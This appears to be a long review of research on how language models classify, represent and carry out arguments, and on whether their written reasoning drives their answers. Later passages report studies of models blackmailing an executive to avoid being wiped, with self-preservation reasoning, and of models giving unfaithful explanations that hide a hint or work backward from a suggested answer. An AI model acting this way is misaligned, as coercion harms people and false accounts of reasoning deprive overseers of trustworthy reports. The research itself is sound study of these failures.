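Argument mining is the use of software to find claims and premises in a text and identify how they are related. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-5.2, on two existing datasets. UKP has over 25,000 sentences from online comments on eight disputed topics, such as abortion and school uniforms, and the model has to classify each sentence as arguing for a position, arguing against it or not arguing at all. Args.me comes from debate websites and pairs each text with a thesis that the text supports or opposes.

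With no training on the task, GPT-5.2 scored 78.0% on UKP, where guessing would score 33%, and 91.9% on Args.me, where guessing would score 50%. An older system based on BERT had already scored 85.3% on Args.me, which makes GPT-5.2's result there less impressive. BERT's success on another test of argument comprehension depended on words that correlated with the right answer, so a high score here may not require much understanding of which statements support which.

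The models' most common mistake was finding an argument where the human annotators had found none. They also had trouble with sentences that concede a point before making another. In one comment, the writer expresses strong support for the right to bear arms, then adds after "but" that something must be done to keep guns out of the wrong hands. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave too much weight to the first half and missed the call for regulation. Pietroń and colleagues counted about 6,900 errors on sentences with contrast words such as "but", and about 1,300 on sentences with words such as "because" and "therefore". These counts don't prove that the words caused the errors, since they leave out similar sentences that the models got right.

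Some of the errors are also debatable. One annotator rechecked 442 sentences about abortion for which GPT-5.2's labels differed from the original ones, and agreed with the model's label on 87.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can tell whether a sentence is for or against a claim. The sentence about the flooding road would count as "for" the claim that the delivery will be late, although it supports that claim only if the bridge is closed. The labels don't distinguish joint support from separate support, or an intermediate conclusion from a premise.

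Soares de Lima, Casanova and Furtado (2026), in *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods*, studied the step from premises to conclusion. They collected 627 mathematical proofs, 400 passages from decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and 99 short texts on everyday policy questions. Three open-weight models, the largest with 753 billion parameters, classified each argument by what it mainly relied on: inference (applying a rule or an earlier result), analogy, contradiction (showing that denying the claim leads to something untenable), case analysis, or none of these. The models classified 57% of the proofs as inference, 32% as case analysis and 10% as contradiction. They classified 84% of the legal passages and 94% of the everyday texts as inference.

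All three models agreed on 79% of the items, but they could have made the same mistakes, and there were no human labels for this scheme to check them against. Soares de Lima and colleagues argue that "inference" wasn't just a fallback, because the models rated their confidence in it at 2.93 out of 3 on average. This is weak support, because Pietroń and colleagues found that such self-ratings have limited reliability.

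A better check compared the models' labels for the legal passages with expert labels that the models hadn't seen. A court may cite an earlier case as authority for a rule, or it may distinguish the case, which means showing that it doesn't apply to the present one. Distinguishing requires a comparison, so the researchers predicted that the models would label it as analogy. They did so for 11 of the 22 passages that distinguished a case and for only 4 of the 79 that cited one as authority. Both kinds of passage cite earlier cases about equally often, so the models must have responded to something other than the citations, perhaps the comparison itself or only phrases that usually accompany one, such as "differs from".

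### Looking for relations in the activations

Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021), in *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, trained probes on seven models, most with about 110 million parameters. One task was to choose the right connective, such as "while" or "although", to go between two clauses. Another was to name the relation between two stretches of text according to Rhetorical Structure Theory, which describes a document as a tree of clauses joined by relations such as elaboration.

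Probes on most of the models could pick the next sentence from four candidates at least 80% of the time. They did much worse at restoring the order of three to seven shuffled sentences, where the best correlation with the true order was about 0.4. GPT-2, the only one of the seven models with the same basic design as current chatbots, was among the weaker ones. It may have been at a disadvantage because its activations at one sentence can't include information about later sentences, whereas BERT's can.

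These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they did not show that the models used the information. Discourse relations are also broader than support, since one sentence can elaborate on another without being a reason to believe it. Another early probe, by Hou and colleagues (2023), came closer to testing inference. According to Pan and colleagues, it recovered trees of reasoning steps from the attention patterns of GPT-2 and LLaMA. Lower layers seemed to select the relevant statements and higher layers to carry out the steps.

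### Backward chaining in a toy model

To find out how a transformer might carry out such steps, some researchers train a toy model, a small network that learns a single artificial task. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, used one with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. They gave it the links of a branching tree in shuffled order, a starting point (the root) and a goal at the end of one branch, and trained it to write the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 points each, it found the whole path in 99.7% of new trees.

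The model does this by backward chaining, starting from the goal and working back through what leads to it. Brinkmann and colleagues used numbers for the points, but the method is easier to follow with claims from the port example. The root is "high tide is at noon", the goal is "the delivery is late", and each link runs from a claim to one of its consequences. High tide at noon leads to a flooded road, which leads to no road being open (given that the bridge is closed), which leads to a late delivery. Other links branch off to irrelevant consequences, such as deep water at the quay.

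| Layer | What the attention head does | What it adds at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stores both ends of each link together, and copies the goal to the last position | The delivery is late |
| 2 | Finds the link that ends in "the delivery is late" and copies its start | No road is open at noon |
| 3 | Finds the link that ends in "no road is open at noon" and copies its start | The other road is flooded at noon |
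| 4 | Finds the link that ends in "the other road is flooded at noon" and copies its start | High tide is at noon |

The chain has now reached the root, so the model can write the first step of the path, "the other road is flooded at noon". Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads in the later layers deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse. After seeing A B, a deduction head copies A when it meets B again:

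$$[A][B] \ldots [B] \rightarrow [A]$$

With six layers, the model can climb at most five links in this way.

To test this account, the researchers paired trees that had the same point at a given distance above the goal but could otherwise differ. They took the head expected to find that point and replaced its output on one tree with its output on the other. The model performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five links, so each head's output carries the point that the account predicts and little else that the model needs.

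For longer paths, the model runs the same procedure in parallel at other positions, such as commas, and joins the partial paths. When this isn't enough, it uses a heuristic and favours any neighbour of the current point that isn't a dead end. So even this tiny network contains both an algorithm that fits the construction view and a heuristic that fits the reproduction view, and which one it relies on depends on how difficult the problem is.

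A tree can't represent an important feature of arguments, which is that some premises support a conclusion only in combination. Each point in a tree has only one link leading to it, so the tree can't show that it took both the closed bridge and the flooded road to cut off the port. Brinkmann and colleagues say that their results don't show that transformers have general reasoning abilities, and that models trained on natural language may solve the task differently.

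*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a single-layer transformer can find paths in trees if it writes down one node at a time. Each written node takes the place of an additional layer.

### Logic puzzles in larger models

In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) looked for similar steps in three models trained on ordinary text, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical puzzle had two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, that A is true, B is false and D is true. The question was whether C is true. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, the models wrote a short proof beginning "A is true". The researchers studied how a model chooses the letter A, because it must first find the right rule and the fact that satisfies it.

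Changing the question from C to E and patching one attention head at a time showed which heads affected the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, these heads fell into four groups that act in sequence. Rule-locating heads attend to the rule that has C as its conclusion, and one of them puts more than 85% of its attention on that C. Mover heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. Fact-processing heads attend to the facts relevant to the rule, and decision heads attend to the letter the model is about to write.

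This procedure also works backward, from the claim in question to a rule that would establish it and then to the facts. Most of it happens only after the model has read the question. Hong and colleagues found similar groups of heads in the other two models. The largest model also had heads for "and" and "or", but such heads seemed to have no strong role in the 9-billion-parameter model.

So these models represent the difference between rules and facts and use it when they begin writing a proof. However, the prompts put the rules and facts under separate headings. Ordinary prose has no such labels, so a model that can identify a rule under the heading "Rules" may not identify one in the middle of a paragraph. Even with the headings, the models got only 70% to 86% of the proofs right.

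Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on the same puzzles. These were almost always right, but their steps were much more entangled, with the same components both processing facts and writing the proof. A large model therefore may not use the mechanism found in a toy model, even on the same task.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to eleven logical rules and to problems with an intermediate step. The researchers tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A simple problem states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with an average. Replacing those for the facts had its effect mainly in early layers, those for the logical expression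 in middle layers, and those for the question in late layers. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts, so it doesn't merely follow the layout of the prompt.

The evidence is stronger for some of the models than for others. The researchers analysed only pairs of problems with opposite answers where the model got both right. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got both right in 75% of pairs, but Mistral-7B did in only 35%. Random guessing would get both right in 25%, so many of Mistral-7B's successes may have been luck.

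Chen and colleagues interpret the shared order as a general strategy for propositional reasoning, which would favour the strong version of the construction view. But the similarity across the eleven rules is mostly in how information moves. The specialised heads they describe mark boundaries, pass information along and look up facts. A model could route information in the same way for every rule and still work out each one by a separate method.

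### Syllogisms and believable conclusions

A rule of inference applies whatever the premises are about. For example, "All A are B" and "All B are C" imply "All A are C" for any A, B and C. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) examined how GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) completes this syllogism. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave C a higher score than B.

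Some early heads push the model towards repeating the first premise, which would give the wrong answer, B. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a later head lowers B's score. Further heads then copy C to the end. The same circuit works when numbers replace the letters or "Each … is" replaces "All … are". Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as error correction and contrast it with the way a human expert would apply a rule.

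The circuit didn't generalise to every valid syllogism. GPT-2 Medium scored at least 60% on only four of fifteen valid forms, the same four for which the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for good performance. It scored 4%, far below chance, on syllogisms of the form "All cats are mammals. No fish are mammals. Therefore, no fish are cats." The model presumably tends to finish with "mammals", repeating a premise.

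People are more willing to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias or a content effect. To look for this effect, Kim and colleagues replaced the letters with words. Some syllogisms had true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." Others had a false premise, such as "All people are blond", and conclusions like "all pilots are blond". Removing the circuit hurt performance on both kinds. Keeping only the circuit was enough for the believable syllogisms but not for the unbelievable ones, so other heads must affect the answer when the content is unbelievable.

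Larger models showed the effect to different degrees. Llama-3.2-1B scored 100% with letters, 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 100%, 99% and 90%. Pythia-1B showed the opposite bias, scoring 31% with true premises and 43% with false ones. Because both scores are so low, it may not be following the premises at all.

All these syllogisms were valid, so the scores measure how often a model failed to draw an unbelievable conclusion that follows. The opposite error is to accept a believable conclusion that doesn't follow, as in "All ferries need fuel. All boats need fuel. So all ferries are boats." A circuit that suppresses a repeated term might produce this error too, because "need fuel" occurs in both premises, but Kim and colleagues didn't test invalid forms.

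The classification study shows a related bias in much larger and more recent models. When gpt-oss-120b misclassified a neutral sentence about the death penalty as an argument, it labelled the sentence as opposing the death penalty two-thirds of the time. Across the three best models, the most common error on marijuana was classifying neutral sentences as favouring legalisation. Pietroń and colleagues suggest that training data biases the models towards finding certain positions on certain topics. The task here is to identify which side a sentence takes, not whether an inference is valid, but in both cases familiar content affects an answer that should depend on how the claims are related.

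### Giving familiar words new roles

A harder test of whether a model can follow stated rules is to replace words in the rules with misleading ones. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges blocks using four actions, such as picking one up. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but gives the actions and relations unrelated names, so that "pick up" might become "attack".

Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, compared several models on both versions. With one set of new names, accuracy fell from 92% to 18% for GPT-4.1 and from 96% to 35% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that the Qwen team released in March 2025. Across fifteen sets of names, QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. The model did worst when the new names suggested a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting. This is also a content effect,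 because the puzzle's logic is the same under every set of names.

QwQ typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to reach a correct solution. Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded its activations each time it mentioned an action and compared them across the sets of names. As the model wrote, its representations of the same action under different names became more similar, though this levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Its representations of different actions became less similar. The representation of "attack", for example, came to depend less on the word and more on what the rules allow.

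To test whether this helps, they averaged the later representations of each action over all the names and added the averages to the model's activations early in its attempts at new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to about ten percentage points, though the average gain was smaller. From layer 20 upwards, these averages worked better than representations from a single set of names, which worked better than random vectors. In the first ten layers, even random vectors helped, probably because they weakened the words' ordinary meanings.

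The averages could also replace the original representations. When the researchers substituted them over a stretch of 2,000 tokens, the model did better when each action had its own average than when the averages were shuffled. But it still solved a reasonable share of puzzles when every action had the same vector, so it doesn't depend on these representations alone and can presumably recover the rules from other parts of the text.

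QwQ is far larger than GPT-2 Medium or the tree-climbing model and was not trained for this experiment, but its training data may have included some form of the puzzle. When the new names were random strings, it identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and solved it in about 2,000 tokens, so the researchers left that set of names out of their analysis.

They also ran QwQ's base model on text that QwQ had written. The base model's representations changed in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. The ability to give a word a new role therefore seems to come from ordinary pretraining. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, reasoning models differ in that they write enough text to use this ability.

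## Whether the written steps produce the conclusion

As QwQ-32B wrote its long attempts at Mystery Blocksworld, its representations of the renamed actions became more useful, which suggests that written reasoning can do more than report a finished result. But a model can also write a step that doesn't affect its answer. If a model includes "That leaves no open road at noon" in its port argument, that sentence may have led it to "late", or the model may have written "late" even without it.

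### How written tokens add depth

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out in a single forward pass. To continue a longer chain, the model has to write a token, which feeds a result back into the first layer. A longer prompt lets the network compute at more positions in parallel, but it doesn't raise the limit, because each layer can still use only results from lower layers.

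In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps a network can carry out in one pass. Their task amounts to following an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations and giving its final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each occurs isn't enough. Without writing down any steps, a network with two layers kept track of about 8 rotations, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Four-layer networks trained to write down the orientation after every rotation got every list right, up to the longest tested, which had 128 rotations.

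Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved more general results. They ask which problems a transformer can solve if it may write *t*(*n*) tokens before answering, for an input of *n* tokens. One of their main results is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

A transformer that writes *t*(*n*) tokens can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps. In the proof, the transformer carries out one step of the machine for each token it writes. The table shows which problems a transformer can solve with different numbers of tokens.

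| Tokens written before the answer | Rough number for an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to the logarithm of *n* | 10 | Hardly more. It still can't decide in general whether one point in a network of one-way links leads to another |
| Proportional to *n* | 1,000 | Follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the 60 orientations |
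| Proportional to *n*² | 1,000,000 | Decide whether one point leads to another |
| Any polynomial in *n* | No single number | Solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claims about what transformers can't do depend on standard but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. The claims about what they can do assume an idealised form of attention and a modified normalisation step. These claims show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In their survey of the field, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) nevertheless count it as known that writing intermediate tokens makes transformers strictly more powerful.

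Trained networks can perform well below what the theory allows. The networks in the rotation experiment did no better than guessing when they skipped writing the orientation after some rotations, even though another four-layer network had followed about 30 rotations in a single pass.

These results don't show that the written steps matter in the port argument. That argument has so few steps that a large model could probably compute them all in one forward pass, without needing the written ones.

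### How later passes use earlier steps

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, looked inside trained networks for the parts that use written steps. They studied tasks that repeat one operation many times. In one, the network multiplies its last result by the next number in the prompt, adds a constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Each step requires the result just written and a number from the prompt. The iteration heads mentioned at the start specialise in this kind of repetition.

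Attention can fetch the last result and the next input, and according to *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025), neurons in the late MLP layers combine them. Each neuron is active only for certain pairs of current state and next input, and it raises the score of the state that should follow. A single layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Pan and colleagues add that this mechanism still works when some written steps are wrong or missing, so the network must also track its progress outside the written text.

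Some developers train models to pass a vector, rather than a word, from the top of the stack back to the bottom, which saves the time needed to write out long explanations. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, examined a three-layer network of this type on the same multiply-and-add task, using remainders after division by 50. On problems with two or three steps, the network's vectors held the intermediate results, and patching the early vectors in the two-step problems showed that the network used them. With four or more steps, the vectors held only the last one or two intermediate results.

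Liang and Pan attribute this to how much earlier information the task lets a network discard. For example, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so most of the information about earlier steps no longer matters, and a network can often get the answer from the last few steps. When they used a prime number instead of 50, multiplying by anything except zero kept all the earlier information, and both accuracy and the traces of step-by-step work declined. So a longer problem doesn't necessarily make a network go through more steps, even when it has room for them.

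### Dots in place of reasons

Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced models' written reasoning with rows of dots and found that the models could still solve some complex problems. Goyal and colleagues (2024) improved models' performance with a special "pause" token. Such meaningless tokens should be no use if written steps help only by carrying results forward. Pan and colleagues suggest that what a model writes may matter less than the extra computation it gets by writing.

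He and colleagues give a different explanation of these results, which fits the architecture better. A dot is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. It only gives the network another position to compute at, which adds width but no depth. Dots could therefore help a model check ten roads for closures at once, but not follow a chain of ten events in which each depends on the last. In the rotation task, He and colleagues replaced the written orientations with filler, random tokens or a fixed template. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

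### Measuring the weight of one sentence

Erasing all the steps shows only that something in them mattered. To find out which sentences mattered, researchers have often interrupted a model after each one and forced it to answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, point out a flaw in this method. If a model always does a crucial calculation near the end, it will answer wrongly whenever it is interrupted before then, and the earlier sentence that led it to do the calculation will seem to have contributed nothing.

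They let the model finish instead. They keep the text before a sentence *S<sub>i</sub>* and generate 100 continuations that begin with *S<sub>i</sub>*, and another 100 in which the model writes a new sentence *T<sub>i</sub>* in its place. They leave out the continuations in which *T<sub>i</sub>* means much the same as *S<sub>i</sub>*, then compare the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

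Here *A* is the answer with the original sentence and *A′* the answer without it. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of proportions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model is writing the port argument, and the sentence is "That leaves no open road at noon". With it, 90 of the 100 continuations conclude that the delivery will be late and 10 that it will be on time. When the model has to write a new sentence, it writes something equivalent in 40 cases, such as "So both roads are shut at midday". Of the other 60, 30 end in "late" and 30 in "on time". The importance is

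$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

If the 40 equivalent cases had been kept, and 36 had ended in "late", the result would have been only 0.21. The sentence would have seemed much less important just because the model tends to write it anyway.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten math problems that the model solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. The most important sentences were those that set out a plan and those that expressed doubt or went back to an earlier point. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower, although calculations had ranked first under forced answering.

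A calculation can score low even if the conclusion depends on it. Once the method is set, the model may reach the same result whichever sentence comes next. So the measure is best at finding the points where the reasoning could have gone differently.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, for a total of 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it set out to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of finishing with the right answer rose sharply. It got 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and noticed that this conflicted with its first answer. After checking its arithmetic, it explained that the first 6 takes only three binary digits (110), because a leading zero doesn't count. Forced answering had not shown the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model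 had not yet done the calculation at that point.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the probabilities of later words changed. Blocking the sentence that introduced the recheck of the 20 had a particularly large effect on the sentences that identified and explained the conflict. In this solution, sentences that read as an objection and a reply were therefore also linked in the model's computation. These dependency measurements are tentative because their average correlation with the resampling results was only 0.20, and a model doesn't normally run with part of its own text hidden.

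### Steps that come back

A model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later. *Thought Anchors* did not correct for this. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Thought Branches* by resampling until the idea no longer reappears. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience, and they measure importance only from continuations in which no later sentence repeats the idea.

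They used this method on a 2025 test by Lynch and colleagues. A model plays an assistant that reads a company's email and discovers that an executive is about to wipe the assistant and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning sometimes includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

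In all four reasoning models that Macar and colleagues studied, sentences about self-preservation were the easiest type to remove, taking about one to four attempts. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003, so the models went on to blackmail about as often without them. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The earlier measure had shown little difference between the types because it counted continuations in which the same idea returned. These experiments used only the models' text, so something like self-preservation could still have affected the decision through the models' activations.

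The same study casts doubt on a common test of whether steps matter, in which researchers insert a sentence of their own and see whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, and sentences from other models, and found that these had little effect on the rate of blackmail. They then had the model generate many possible next sentences and chose ones with the same meanings. These had a much larger effect and in some cases stopped the blackmail entirely. An inserted sentence may have little effect because it is out of place in the model's reasoning, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model's own steps don't affect its conclusion.

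### Causes that the text leaves out

A written step can affect the answer and still be part of a false account of how the model reached it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that reordering the options in multiple-choice questions changed models' answers, but the models wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the order. Later work found similar omissions in reasoning models. According to Pan and colleagues, when Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put the answer in the prompt as a hint, models often made up a derivation for it without acknowledging the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too, including cases where a model corrected an earlier mistake without saying so.

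In one attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backward from an answer the user had suggested to an intermediate result that would lead to it. Suppose the last step of a calculation multiplies by 5 and the user has suggested 4. The model can divide 4 by 5 and write 0.8 as the result of the previous step, and the reader will think that it calculated 0.8 from the question. The model also gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, claiming to have carried the one when it had found the right sum by another method. Working backward is worse because the written steps seem to confirm an answer that nobody has checked.

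A hint could influence a model's answer in two ways. The model might adopt the hinted answer at once and write reasoning to justify it while hiding the hint's role, or the hint might bias one step after another until the reasoning leads to that answer. To find out which, Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences into a prompt that didn't contain the hint and had the model complete the reasoning 100 times.

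The more sentences Macar and colleagues pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. This suggests that a hint can influence the answer through the text itself, by slightly biasing many of the choices made in writing it. For example, "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often in reasoning that followed a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". In their account, the steps help produce the model's answer but don't mention the hint that biased them.

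The experiment doesn't show that the hint affects the answer only through the written reasoning, because a model that can still see the hint may also attend to it directly when it answers. The cases were also unusual, since hints of this kind change the answer less than 20% of the time. Developers who monitor their models' written reasoning for signs of deception may therefore find a bias throughout the text but no single false sentence.

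### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

If a model has settled on its answer before it writes any reasons, those reasons can't have produced it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a test for this on yes-or-no questions. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They computed a steering direction in the usual way, by subtracting the average activation for questions the model went on to answer with no from the average for those it answered with yes. They then measured how closely the activation on a new question aligned with this direction. On most tasks in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a probe at this position scored over 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and steering along its direction changed the answer in more than half of cases.

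Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for a model's decision whether to call an external tool. A linear probe could sometimes decode the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Steering the model reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

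These results show that something in the activations already favours one answer and can affect the outcome, but they don't show that the written steps have no effect. Steering at the start also changes the reasoning the model then writes. That reasoning might only justify a decision already made, or it might be how steering changes the decision. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by pasting the steered reasoning into an unsteered run, as Macar and colleagues did with hints.

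In other experiments, the decision appeared late. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports on a model that reasons about whether to act or abstain. Three-quarters of the way through its reasoning, a probe on the activations scored 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the 0.63 scored by a classifier that used only the text. At the end, the probe scored 0.976. That final score is weak evidence of when the model decided, because by then the probe may be detecting a decision that the model has already written down.

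A model's answer can also settle partway through its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts off the reasoning after each step and samples answers from there. It looks for a "commitment boundary", beyond which further steps no longer affect the answer, and finds that probes can locate it in several families of models. In a long chain, then, perhaps only the early steps help produce the answer.

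The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares probes with the answers a model gives when asked directly at successive points in a calculation. The direct answer usually became correct, and stayed correct, only near the end. A probe might find the right answer much earlier, but the model might still give a different answer if asked then, or its answer might change after later steps. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that a probe may respond to what the model is about to write rather than to its final answer.

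The question's difficulty probably matters too. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* describes one study in which probes found the final answer early for easy multiple-choice questions, and another in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end.

### Problems that need their steps

He et al. interrupted Qwen3-32B's reasoning on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, and made the model answer immediately. After a quarter, half and three-quarters of the reasoning, it got 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems right. At those points, its written reasoning already contained the answers to 16%, 38% and 68% of them. Its accuracy was slightly below these figures each time, but should have been above them if the model had often worked out an answer before writing it.

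Replacing all the reasoning with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these problems by 82 percentage points. On MATH-500, a collection of mostly easier problems, the same change lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 points, and they still solved 13% to 33% of the problems.

The strongest argument that written reasoning contributes to the conclusion concerns problems with more dependent steps than a model can compute in one pass. He et al. prove that on these problems, any accuracy above what a fixed number of passes could reach must come from the content of the written text. The proof holds regardless of how the model was trained. Macar et al. cite a related argument by Emmons et al. (2025) that a model has to state its goals and conclusions explicitly when a problem is too complex for a single pass.

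The proof doesn't show which real problems are of this kind, and nobody knows what accuracy a single pass could reach on AIME. A model may also depend on written steps for other reasons. Qwen3-32B, given the rotation task in words, was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations when it could reason in full, and at most 3% of the time without its reasoning. Depth alone can't explain this gap, since a two-layer network trained on the task followed eight rotations in one pass. Qwen3-32B had presumably never learned to do the task without writing out the steps.

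A chain of steps can be necessary for the conclusion and still be misleading or even unreadable. The proof requires only that the tokens carry information forward, so it would apply equally to a code that only the model could read. A chain can also include both an essential calculation and a false explanation of why the model chose it.

Shuffling the sentences after the model had finished writing its reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, because the model only had to find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the reasoning did, although the answer still appeared in at least a third of the shuffled texts. A model therefore needs the earlier steps to reach its conclusion, but it can repeat that conclusion later without working through the argument again.

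Written reasoning also helps when the evidence is uncertain. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had models try four buttons to find the one that gave red 90% of the time, when the others gave red half the time. Models lost some success by choosing the wrong buttons to try and some by drawing poor conclusions from their evidence. Across eight models, longer reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choices by only 3.0 points. In this task, writing mainly helped models combine what they had already observed, which is close to what they must do in an argument.

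An analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues (2025), cited by Pan and colleagues, found that writing out steps helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and made little difference or hurt performance elsewhere. Pan and colleagues also cite several studies in which models reached correct answers after seeing worked examples with invalid reasoning, as long as the examples kept a coherent structure. A model is therefore more likely to reach the same conclusion with or without written steps on an everyday question, like the port delivery, than on a mathematics problem.

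## Arguments about unfamiliar problems

On the reproduction view, a model's arguments should fail when somebody changes their form but not their logic. A person who understands the port argument can still follow it if the premises come in a different order or somebody adds that the bridge is green. In 2024 and 2025, several groups made changes like these to school mathematics problems and puzzles, and the models they tested often failed. Critics have since found other explanations for many of the failures, and the best current models solve much harder problems than these.

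### School mathematics with the details changed

GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level word problems. A model may have been trained on the questions and their answers, so in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on them. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the models wrote out their steps.

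Most of the models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 87% to 79%, though GPT-4o's hardly changed (95.0% and 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The researchers also made the problems longer. For example, they took a question about the price of an hour-long phone call whose rate drops after ten minutes, and added a second drop after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. With two additions of this kind, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell to 42%, while that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stayed above 92%.

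Adding a clause that didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Across the whole set, such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 95% to 63%, o1-preview's from 93% to 77%, and Phi-3-mini's from 81% to 18%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate solution steps from their training data, where a number in a problem is usually needed for the solution.

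The smaller drops may be partly chance. The study used only 100 original questions, and a model that solves 90% of such problems in the long run will usually score between 84% and 96% on a set of 100. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) uses this work as a case study. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the differences aren't statistically significant under these critics' assumptions, but defend their own assumptions.

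Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the comparison on 20 of the open models, allowing for the fact that some questions are harder than others:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_j + u_i$$

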